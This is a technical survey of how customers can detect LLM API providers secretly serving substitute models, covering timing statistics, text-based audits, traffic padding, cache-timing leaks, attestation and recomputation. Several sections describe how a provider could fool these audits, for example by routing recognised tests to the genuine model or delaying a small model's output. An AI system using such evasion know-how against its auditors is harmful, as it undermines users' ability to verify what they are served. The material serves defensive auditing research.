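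Suppose the average inter-token time of a reply varies with a standard deviation of 6 ms, and the tester wants to detect a difference of 2 ms. The formula gives

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 6² ÷ 2² ≈ 190

requests to each service. Detecting a difference of 1 ms would take four times as many.

This formula assumes the requests are independent and chance is the only source of error. More requests reduce random noise but not drift, a shift that affects all the measurements from a given period. Suppose both services run the same model, but heavier load makes the suspect 1 ms slower throughout the test. With 190 requests to each service, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 ms, and the test raises a false alarm about 37% of the time. With 19,000 requests, the standard error falls to 0.06 ms and a false alarm is practically certain.

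Spreading the same number of requests over several days gives a more precise estimate than sending them all in one day. If the timing gap between two honest services shifts randomly from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.5 ms, sending 1,900 requests to each service in one day leaves an uncertainty of about 1.5 ms. Sending 190 a day to each for ten days reduces it to about 0.5 ms. Averaging over days does not remove the effect of a lasting change, such as new hardware.

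### Why most alarms can be false

Even a test that is usually right can produce mostly false alarms if substitution is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 endpoints serve a substitute model, and a test detects 97.7% of them but wrongly flags 2.3% of the other 9,900. It would produce about 98 true alarms and 228 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms would be correct.

The 97.7% matches the balanced accuracy of Pouryousef and colleagues' traffic classifier, but subtracting that accuracy from 100% does not give a false-alarm rate. The classifier chose only among ten known models on one server. A false-alarm rate is the share of honest services that a test flags, and those services may run on hardware and software that were not in the classifier's data.

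In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that identified familiar model variants much more reliably than it detected new ones. They asked 25 open models to write random sequences of two words or symbols, and changed the models' settings, instructions or weights to produce 237 variants. When the classifier had examples of every variant, it picked the right one from 32 replies 77% of the time. When 10% of the variants were unfamiliar, it detected 41% of them, and only 23% of the variants it flagged as new were actually new. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 15% of the familiar variants. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, if only 1% of the variants had been new, about 3% of its flags would have been correct.

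### Evidence that providers substitute models

Substitution seems to be much more common in some parts of the market than in others. *Real Money, Fake Models* reports the most worrying results, which come from unofficial resellers. It identified 17 of these "shadow APIs", which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the APIs, and four had closed by the time the study was written up.

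The study tested 24 endpoints from three of these services with LLMmap, a tool that compares a model's replies to chosen questions with a library of known models. For 11 of the 24 (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In a separate check on endpoints whose models were known, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-flag rate, errors of this kind would account for fewer than one of the 11 mismatches on average.

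Not all 11 look like attempts to save money. Four matched small open models from other developers; for example, an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B. Three matched another version or mode of a DeepSeek model. The remaining four matched a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would be unlikely to save money.

The closest match returned by a model-identification tool can be wrong. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics exam. Qwen2.5-7B, which has a similar number of parameters to GLM-4-9B, scored 3% on the same exam, so GLM-4-9B is unlikely to have written most of the endpoints' answers. The endpoints differed from the official service in some way, but the tool may have returned the nearest entry in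 an incomplete library.

All three services passed the identity check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they scored about 37% on medical questions, compared with 84% for Google's official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* suggests that they may have served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. If so, customers were getting much less than the advertised service, even though the model's name was correct.

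Other surveys found lower rates. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, and Parikh found few mismatches on OpenRouter. None of these samples represents the whole market, but an alarm about an anonymous reseller deserves more weight than the same alarm about a provider in a group where substitution is rare.

### Tests that use the returned text

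Tests of a model's output text try to separate the model's own characteristics from the effects of how a provider runs it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare each reply with many replies from a trusted copy of the model. Their test, RUT, requires the tester to run the model locally, so it works only for open models.

For each prompt, the tester gets one reply from the API and, for example, 100 from the local copy. The software scores each reply by where its words fall in the reference model's ranking of likely words. If the API's reply scores above 37 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.37. When the API serves the same model with the same settings, these ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. A different model tends to produce too many high or low ranks. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test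 of evenness, flags the service if ranks this uneven would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

RUT uses ordinary prompts and needs only one API reply to each, so a provider would find the test hard to recognise. Zhu and colleagues found it better than two other statistical tests at detecting whether a model had been compressed, trained further, given hidden instructions or completely replaced. But their experiments used the same generation settings for both of the models being compared, and a real provider may have chosen different ones.

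Fang and colleagues' method, KBF, also works on closed models because it uses the official API as its reference. Its questions cover obscure numerical facts near the limit of the reference model's knowledge. Nearly every model gives the same answers to common questions, and even a single model answers very obscure ones inconsistently. KBF uses questions in between, which the reference model answers the same way each time, even if wrongly, and other models often answer differently. On these questions, four reference models repeated their earlier answers 84–93% of the time, while other models matched those answers 44–79% of the time.

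KBF first measures how often the reference disagrees with its own earlier answers, and sets a cautious upper limit on that rate. It flags a service whose disagreements exceed the limit by more than chance would explain. In tests on 16 commercial endpoints, it caught all 155 substitutions that could have saved a provider money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 honest trials. Sixteen trials are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a test with a true rate of 17% would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 16 trials. Another 30 honest trials, with changed instructions and settings, also produced no false alarms. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once Fang and colleagues had prepared the reference answers.

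*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a test that asks models for random numbers and strings instead of facts. Models are poor at producing random output, and each has its own biases. IRIS runs a small pilot on known models to calculate how many requests it will need, then fixes that number before contacting the suspect service.

Text tests such as IRIS can also be very sensitive to ordinary deployment choices. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to differences in quantization and in the programs that carry out calculations on the chips. Customers may want to know about quantization, but an IRIS alarm alone doesn't show that a provider has switched to another model.

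### Detecting partial substitution

A provider can make substitution much harder to detect by replacing only some of the replies. Suppose the reference model's answers differ from its earlier ones 10% of the time, and a substitute's answers differ from them 40% of the time. If the substitute handles 10% of requests, the overall rate of differing answers is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. A test that allows up to 15%, to avoid accusing honest providers, would miss the substitution.

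KBF has a separate method for this case. It sends each group of questions to the suspect service twice and compares the results with a recent check of the reference, which also guards against changes over time. In simulations, it detected 95% of cases in which the provider had replaced as little as 15% of the replies.

IRIS counts replies that would be unusual for the advertised model and can estimate the substituted share:

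share ≈ (observed rate − honest rate) ÷ (substitute's rate − honest rate)

If 2% of honest replies, 42% of the substitute's replies and 14% of the suspect's replies are unusual, the estimated share of replaced replies is (14 − 2) ÷ (42 − 2), or 30%. With 30% of replies replaced, IRIS detected an average of 85% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. This average covers only pairs of models that a preliminary check had found sufficiently different. The false-alarm rate does not cover honest services with different hardware, which the comparison of providers suggests the test could flag very often.

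*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this problem more directly. Its test measures how surprising each token is to a local copy of the advertised model, and compares that with how surprising a typical token would be at the same point:

z = sum of (surprise − expected surprise) ÷ √(sum of the variances)

A provider's settings usually shift the scores of all its replies together, so the software first finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall. It then counts the replies that still score above 3, because a substitute model tends to produce some replies that remain surprising at any temperature.

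To set the alarm threshold, the software runs the real model locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and uses the one that produces the most unusual replies. The configurations include penalties that discourage repetition, without which the service run by the model's own developer would have failed the test. With these penalties included, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. That figure leaves out endpoints that compressed the weights to 4 bits, added their own instructions or ignored the requested temperature.

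With 200 requests and 10% of the replies replaced, the test's detection rate for the main substitutes ranged from 33% for Qwen3.8-27B with very short replies to 100% for Gemma-4-31B with ordinary requests. Detection also depended on the substitute's source. With ordinary requests to Qwen3.8-27B, the test detected an older Qwen model 69% of the time when it came from one provider, but never when it came from its developer's platform.

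*API-TAIL* also recalibrated RUT to allow for the same range of honest settings. RUT then had almost no false alarms but detected none of the 10% substitutions. This result doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' results with matched settings, because it comes from a competitor's adaptation of RUT, tested only on short replies. But it shows how much detection power a test can lose when it has to allow for honest variation.

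| Test | Reference needed | False alarms | Partial substitution detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUT | Local copy of the model | 5% by design, if settings match | None at 10%, after recalibration by *API-TAIL* |
| KBF | Official API | 0 of 16 trials, and 0 of 30 with changed settings | 95% at 15%, in simulation |
| IRIS | Trusted endpoint and samples from likely substitutes | 1.7% against the same reference | 85% on average at 30%, for sufficiently different models |
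| *API-TAIL* | Local copy of the model | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints | 33–100% at 10% for the main substitutes, none in the worst case |

### What timing adds to a text test

Text tests are better than timing at distinguishing a change of model from a change of load, because a busy server normally returns the same kind of text more slowly. Where the service returns log-probabilities, tracking them is cheaper and more sensitive than testing text, though they also respond to changes in hardware and software. Timing is useful mainly because the customer gets a measurement with every streamed reply, at no extra cost and without sending special questions. The customer can therefore use it to monitor all their normal traffic and see when a closer check is worthwhile.

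Timing could also help detect partial substitution. Suppose a provider sends 10% of requests to a model that takes 20 ms less per token, and each model's timings vary with a standard deviation of 6 ms. The average falls by only 2 ms, but the substituted replies stand out individually. If the customer selects replies that are at least 12 ms per token faster than normal, they will catch about 91% of the substituted replies and 2% of the genuine ones. About 82% of the selected replies then come from the substitute, compared with 10% of all replies, which makes a text test much more likely to detect it. The customer would have to select the fastest replies from the reference too, because speculative decoding also makes predictable text arrive faster.

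A second signal strengthens the case for a substitution only to the extent that its false alarms are independent of the first signal's. The signals can still be correlated overall, since a substitution should affect both. In the earlier example, one alarm meant a 30% chance of substitution. An alarm from a second test with the same error rates and independent false alarms would raise this to 95%. If half of the honest services that triggered the first test also triggered the second because of the same software update, the chance would rise only to 46%.

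Combining the wait for the first token with the speed of the stream gives weak evidence of a model change, because heavy load affects both. Combining timing with token counts is better, because load changes the timing but not the number of tokens in a fixed prompt. An update to the serving software could still change both. Two text tests may both give wrong results if the provider adds a hidden instruction.

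*Real Money, Fake Models* combined four kinds of evidence for its 24 endpoints, including whether response times varied more than twice as much as on the official API. They did at 6 of the 11 endpoints whose fingerprint matched another model, and at 6 of the 13 whose fingerprint matched the advertised one. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but its response times on the mathematics exam varied 2.5 to 4.7 times as much as on Google's API. Unstable timing therefore did little to distinguish the two groups, and counting it as further evidence against an endpoint would have overstated the case.

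## What a provider can hide, alter or imitate

Even a customer who combines several signals relies on the provider not to alter them. The provider can shape a signal, changing it so that it reveals less, or forge it, changing it so that it supports a false conclusion, such as that a different model is being served. Several companies already shape their traffic to protect users from eavesdroppers, and researchers have measured how well this works. They have studied forging much less, so most estimates of the resources it requires are based on how serving hardware and software work.

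### Random padding

Providers began padding streamed answers in 2024, after researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed that an eavesdropper could partly reconstruct a chatbot's answers from the lengths of encrypted packets. Cloudflare, which runs models for customers and also relays requests to other companies' models, had the same leak. In a streamed answer about Portugal, the packets carrying "Port" and "ug" had lengths of 95 and 93, each 91 plus the length of the token.

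To hide token lengths, Cloudflare added a field called "p", which holds a random number of characters, to every message. In its published example, the token " a" has 29 characters of padding and " southern" has two, so the shorter token makes the longer message. Customers did not have to change their software. Cloudflare also pads the answers that other companies' models send through its gateway, so an intermediary can change the packet sizes of a model it does not run.

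McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI and Microsoft added a similar random-length field in 2025. In their NetEcho study, Zhang and colleagues knew of no API provider except Cloudflare that claimed to use padding. The two accounts may differ because they describe different months.

Random padding hides the length of a single token much better than the length of a whole answer. If each token gets between 0 and 36 extra characters, nobody can read the length of one token from its packet. Over 500 tokens, however, the random variation largely averages out. An observer who subtracts the average padding can estimate the answer's total length with a standard deviation of about 240 characters, roughly a tenth of a typical 500-token answer.

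### Three defences against one eavesdropper

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: padding, grouping several tokens into each message, and injecting false packets. The eavesdropper in their experiment wanted to find people asking whether money laundering is legal. To simulate this, the researchers sent commercial models 100 versions of that question, 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations using packet sizes and times.

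The score is the area under the precision–recall curve. The software ranks conversations from most to least suspicious. Someone working down the list finds more of the target conversations but also more false alarms, so recall rises while precision usually falls. The area is the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about 50% here because nearly half the recordings were about money laundering.

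| Defence | Service tested | Score before | Score after | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini, hosted by Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | Real traffic with and without padding |
| Five tokens per message | GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Simulation on recorded traffic |
| False packets | GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Simulation on recorded traffic |

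McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for this comparison because the defences worked less well on it, which is why the drops are only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. For most of the other models they tried, grouping five or more tokens removed most of the risk. For xAI's Grok 3 mini, adding false packets lowered the score based on packet sizes alone from 90.0% to 72.1%, but required two to three times as much traffic.

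Grouping tokens can also fail. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 services already sent about 4.4 tokens per message and still scored 99%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens per message and scored 83.5%.

The padded service remained exposed through its timing and the running total of sizes over the answer. Random padding does not hide timing, and timing alone had given scores of up to 82% on the Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini.

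A drop of a few points may still matter a good deal in practice, because the target conversations would be rare in real surveillance. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target in 10,000 conversations. For the 17 services that scored 97% or more, the projected precision was 100% when the software caught a fifth of the targets. For the next service down, which scored 93.4%, it was 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks.

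That projection is based on little data, though. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 2,300 ordinary conversations. In a set that small, a single false alarm would lower the projected precision from 100% to 4.5% at that level of recall.

None of these tests measured whether the eavesdropper could still identify the model. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier identified models best from packet sizes and bursts, so padding and grouping would probably weaken it, but it still identified the right model two times in three from timing alone.

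### Defences that end at the next company

Shaping no longer protects a stream once someone repackages it. Zhang and colleagues sorted services into seven kinds of deployment and found that only one was fully protected, the chat pages that the makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini run themselves.

Researchers measured how often software could identify which of ten medical topics a conversation was about. It succeeded 73% of the time on the GPT-4o API, which grouped tokens. It succeeded 92% of the time on a chatbot built on the GPT API with standard web software, because the chatbot resent the text to the user one token at a time. The rate was about the same, 91.6%, for the researchers' own test service, which padded its stream before a chatbot resent it. A more elaborate attack recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation.

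### Why random delays average out

Timing is harder to hide than size. *Where the Savings Go* calculates how much random delay a provider would need to add to hide a prompt-cache hit from other customers. The tests used open models on servers the researchers controlled and did not measure any commercial service.

A cache hit reduces the work for one request, so the requests queued behind it also start sooner. On an otherwise idle server, a hit that skipped 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier. If a provider delays only the reply to the request that hit the cache, the signal therefore remains in the timing of the other replies.

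The study measures the leak as an advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of that answer when it isn't. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every answer is correct. When only the fast reply was disguised, the advantage stayed between 0.96 and 0.99.

Suppose the provider instead adds an independent random delay, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of σ, to every response. An observer who compares the average of k responses with the average of k others can then achieve at least

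advantage = 2Φ(s ÷ (2√(σₑ² + 2σ²/k))) − 1

Here s is the time shift caused by the cache hit, σₑ is the server's own timing noise, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The added noise appears as σ²/k, so its effect shrinks as the observer collects more responses. With a shift of 69 ms, added noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms, eight responses in each group and no other noise, the advantage is above 0.99. To reduce the advantage to 0.1, the provider would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 550 ms, or eight times the shift.

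Measurements agree with the theorem. Noise of 20 ms, which an earlier proposal had reported as sufficient, mostly left an advantage above 0.98, though it fell to 0.67 for one short hit with a shift of only 10 ms. Another kind of random delay, usually short but occasionally long, cut the advantage to 0.1 only when the average delay reached 9 to 16 times the shift. This added an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response.

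The same averaging helps a customer who is checking a model. In the earlier example, where replies varied by 6 ms, detecting a 2 ms difference in inter-token time took about 190 requests to each service. If the provider added random noise of 20 ms to each reply's average, the customer would need about 2,300 requests to each, which is inconvenient but still feasible.

If a provider delayed every token from the faster model by exactly 2 ms, the difference in average timing would disappear, and sending more requests would not reveal it.

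### Releasing answers at fixed times

A provider can also hold every protected answer until a set time. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, describe a system that holds the first token until the 97th percentile of the delay for uncached prompts. Cached replies then arrive when only the slowest 3% of uncached ones would still be missing. The extra delay is

delay added = max(0, target time − actual time)

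and the system shifts the rest of the stream by the same amount. If it held back only the first token, the tokens that piled up behind it would arrive in a telltale burst.

Mirage's delay raised the time to first token from about 150 to 418 ms in a test with Llama 3 8B. To spare ordinary users, Mirage starts delaying replies only after an account has tried more than one continuation of the same sensitive text. In Yan and Zhang's tests, it cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 92.4% to 0.2%. They also trained classifiers to tell cached from uncached replies, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. One that used 20 timings per prompt scored 0.96 without the defence and 0.53 with it. The defence reduced the leak but did not remove it, since classifiers that saw the whole stream still scored 0.60 to 0.63 on a larger model.

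They also tried imitating the normal spread of uncached delays instead of its slow end. This cut the average added delay from 35 to 10 ms, but the classifier's score rose to 0.67. The uncached prompts in the test were slower than the recent ones the software had learned from, so the delays it imitated were too short.

Mirage probably does not close the leak described in *Where the Savings Go*. It delays replies to suspicious requests, but unrelated requests queued behind them would pass through normally. It also does not delay the first attempt, and the method in *Where the Savings Go* needs only one attempt. Neither paper refers to the other, so nobody seems to have tested Mirage against this leak.

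A provider can in principle fully conceal whether one customer's request reused text cached for another. *Where the Savings Go* describes a server that simulates its schedule as if no such reuse had occurred and releases every response at the simulated time. The proof covers a single server with exact timers and outputs unaffected by other requests in the batch. Since the provider knows only approximately how long the skipped work would have taken, it has to lengthen every step that might contain a hit. In the paper's illustration, these delays use up the time saved by a 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds and continue to accumulate.

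Customers would gain nothing from such a system. Another theorem in the study limits the average benefit that a customer can draw from a text that k other accounts have sent:

average benefit ≤ R × k × ε

where ε is the largest advantage the system allows and R is the range of possible benefits. With five other accounts, an advantage of 0.01 and benefits capped at one second, the limit is 50 ms. With no leak at all it is zero, and only the provider keeps the saving.

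Even when a provider releases output at fixed times, hardware behavior can reveal cache hits. In a small test, a chip ran faster after a cache hit had left it idle, so it missed fewer release deadlines. An observer's advantage in telling hits from misses was 0.98 with no safety margin and 0.55 with a 2% margin. A 5% margin left no detectable signal in the first run, but a repeat with a different calibration still gave an advantage between 0.19 and 0.57 at three of the four margins tested.

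### Slowing down is easier than speeding up

Mirage's formula includes "max(0, …)" because a gateway can hold back a token that has arrived but cannot send one that the model has not produced. A provider that wants to pass off a small model as a large one can therefore add delays to match the large model's speed. On the H100 in the earlier example, a dense model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters would need only about 5 ms per token, so the provider could release its tokens at the 42 ms pace of the 70-billion-parameter model.

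A provider can delay a small model's responses to match the speed of a large model while losing very little server capacity. The waiting happens after the computation, so the chip can work on other customers' requests in the meantime. In Yan and Zhang's throughput test, which delayed 5% of requests, the delays had no visible effect on how many requests the server could handle. Delays normally lose a provider some goodwill, but here customers expect the slow speed because they think they are using the large model.

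To do the reverse and serve the 70-billion-parameter model at the smaller one's maximum speed, the provider would need almost nine times the memory bandwidth, or would have to read less data for each token. An observer can therefore rule out a declared combination of model, precision and hardware if the stream is too fast for it, but can't confirm the combination from a matching speed.

The limit applies only to newly generated text. A provider can send a stored answer at any speed, so a customer testing the service has to use prompts the provider has not seen. The first token is easier to speed up than the rest, because the service could send a stock opening word before the main model finishes reading the prompt.

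A substituting provider also has an easier task than Mirage, which must make two kinds of request on the same server indistinguishable even to someone who measures both repeatedly. The provider only has to stay within the range that customers accept from honest services, which is wide because load, hardware and software vary so much.

### What it would take to forge each signal

The table's entries are judgements based on how each signal arises, because researchers have tested few of these forgeries. "Relay" means any company that passes the reply on, including a reseller.

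| Signal | Who can change it | Cost of changing it | What a convincing imitation needs | What stays hard to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | Server operator or relay | Longer waits | Delays that vary with prompt length and load | A quick, relevant start on a long new prompt |
| Speed of the stream | Server operator or relay | Little to slow it, more hardware to speed it up | The right pace for both predictable and unusual text | New text above the hardware's limit |
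| Cache speed-ups | Server operator; a relay can hide them | Lost speed | Faster replies that match the reported cached tokens | A saving larger than the work skipped |
| Packet sizes and grouping | Server operator or relay | Slightly more traffic | The advertised model's token boundaries and message format | Very little |
| Model name and other labels | Server operator or relay | Almost nothing | The same story in every field and error message | Nothing |
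| Token counts | Server operator or relay | Almost nothing if the tokenizer is public | A recount with the advertised tokenizer | A false count for visible text |
| Log-probabilities | Server operator; a relay can remove or rewrite them | Nothing to withhold, much more to imitate | The genuine model, or very close estimates | Ordinary values for text from another model |
| Numerical traces of hardware | Server operator; a relay can round the numbers | Little to blur, much to imitate | The claimed chips, software and batch sizes | Exact values without the genuine model |
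| Power draw | Operator of the machine or building | Wasted electricity, or batteries | The level and rhythm of the declared work | Using less energy than the work needs |

A provider could imitate the genuine model's log-probabilities by writing each answer with a cheaper model and having the genuine one score the finished text in a single pass, as it would a prompt. Scoring takes less time than generating the answer with the genuine model, but the provider still has to keep that model loaded, which uses up part of the saving. The scores would also show that the genuine model gave some of the words low probabilities. Withholding log-probabilities is far simpler and does not look suspicious, since most of the OpenRouter endpoints in Chauvin and colleagues' study returned none.

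Power use, like speed, can be faked in only one direction. An operator can run meaningless work to make a small job look large, but it cannot run the declared computation on less energy than its chips require.

### What makes forging easier or harder

If a provider can recognise a test, it can send the test to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. Every signal the tester sees, including the text, will then be authentic. Recognition can be quick, as with Mirage's check for suspicious patterns, which takes about 6.4 millionths of a second per request. Some tests would also be simple to pick out, such as the hourly request for a single token after the letter "x" in Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring.

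Tests that resemble ordinary work are much safer from special treatment. *Where the Savings Go* argues that if attackers' requests look like those of some group of honest customers, any rule that blocks the attackers without looking at cache hits must block that group equally often. Likewise, a provider that cannot distinguish a customer's tests from, say, a batch of document summaries can send the tests to the genuine model only by sending the summaries there too, and so loses the saving on them.

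A reseller can slow a stream, repackage it and rewrite its labels, but it cannot make the developer's servers respond sooner. Customers can also compare the reseller's service with the developer's. A developer controls every layer, and customers usually have no independent copy of a closed model to compare with the developer's service.

A model is harder to imitate when several signals must agree. A substitute that has been slowed down must match the genuine service's first-token delay on short and long prompts and its response to busy hours, and must speed up on predictable text if the genuine service does. Its token counts must also match the text. A provider that adjusts each of these separately is likely to get at least one wrong.

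Agreement among the signals is still not proof, because a provider could derive them all from one simulation. The concealment design in *Where the Savings Go* already does something similar by releasing every response on a simulated schedule. This works only if the real computation always finishes before the simulated one, as it usually would with a much smaller model. The provider would also need an accurate timing model of the service it was imitating, and Mirage's cheaper version shows how easily such a model can underestimate how long the service takes.

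Where a measurement is taken also matters. A customer's clock is independent of the provider, but the provider's gateway can alter the stream before it reaches the customer. A processing time in a response header comes from closer to the model, but the provider writes it. An inspector's meter on a power cable avoids both problems if the operator cannot reach the meter or put a battery between it and the chips.

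### Privacy and outside checks

Padding that protects a conversation from an eavesdropper also hides information from anyone trying to identify the model from encrypted traffic. The customer loses far less information, because the customer's software decrypts the messages and can ignore the padding. Padding therefore mainly affects network operators and researchers who measure other people's traffic.

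Grouping or delaying tokens to hide information from eavesdroppers also removes evidence the customer could use. When a service sends five tokens at once, the customer loses the timing of each token and may no longer see where one ends and the next begins. Releasing tokens at fixed times hides differences in computing speed from everyone outside the server. A provider could include a timestamp for each token inside the encrypted message, where eavesdroppers couldn't read it, but the customer would have to trust the provider to report the times accurately.

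The privacy gained from padding clearly outweighs the evidence lost. McDonald and Bar Or worry that governments and network operators could search for people who discuss politics, health or legal trouble. Customers who want to check a model can still examine its text, an option that doesn't help the people being searched for. Uniform timing is harder to justify because it slows the service and removes evidence that customers can get free with every reply.

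Some privacy measures avoid this conflict. *Where the Savings Go* recommends separate caches for groups of users who should not learn about one another. Customers can still measure hits on their own earlier prompts under this arrangement.

### Attestation and recomputation

When a customer cannot trust the provider, stronger evidence has to come from the computation itself. One approach is remote attestation on protected hardware. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When the protected program starts, the hardware calculates a hash, a short digital summary, of the software and signs it. If the program also includes the model's weights in a signed hash, anyone with an open model's published weights can check that they match the hash.

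For a closed model, the hash of the weights shows only that they are the same as before, or the same as those an auditor has examined. A router outside the protected area could still send a request elsewhere, so the customer also needs proof that a particular reply came from the protected program. To provide that proof, the program has to sign the reply or hold the encryption key for the connection. The signed record also has to cover hidden instructions and generation settings.

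Attestation moves the customer's trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer, but the provider usually has the machine in its building and can attempt physical attacks on it. Large models are also harder to protect, because the protected system has to include all the chips that share the model and the connections between them.

Recomputation needs no special chip. The provider commits to a record of each request, reply and model version, for example by publishing a hash. An auditor then chooses some records at random and runs them again on the declared model. The commitment has to come first, or the provider could redo the selected replies with the declared model. Because the auditor already has the reply, it can check all the tokens in one pass, which is faster than generating them again.

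A modest sample is enough to catch frequent substitution. If the provider replaces 10% of replies and the auditor recomputes 30, the sample will include at least one replacement 96% of the time. If the provider replaces only 1%, the auditor must recompute about 300 for a 95% chance of including one.

These figures assume that the auditor can recognise a replacement. Rounding can make replies differ slightly even when the model hasn't been replaced. Removing the variation caused by batching requires special programs called batch-invariant kernels, which *Where the Savings Go* reports were missing from vLLM 0.26. Without them, the auditor has to allow some difference, and a lightly compressed version of the model may fall within that allowance.

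The auditor also needs the weights, which the developer of a closed model would share only under strict conditions, if at all. A sample of real traffic also contains users' conversations. The auditor could send its own prompts instead, but they would have to look ordinary, or the provider could detect them and route only those to the genuine model.
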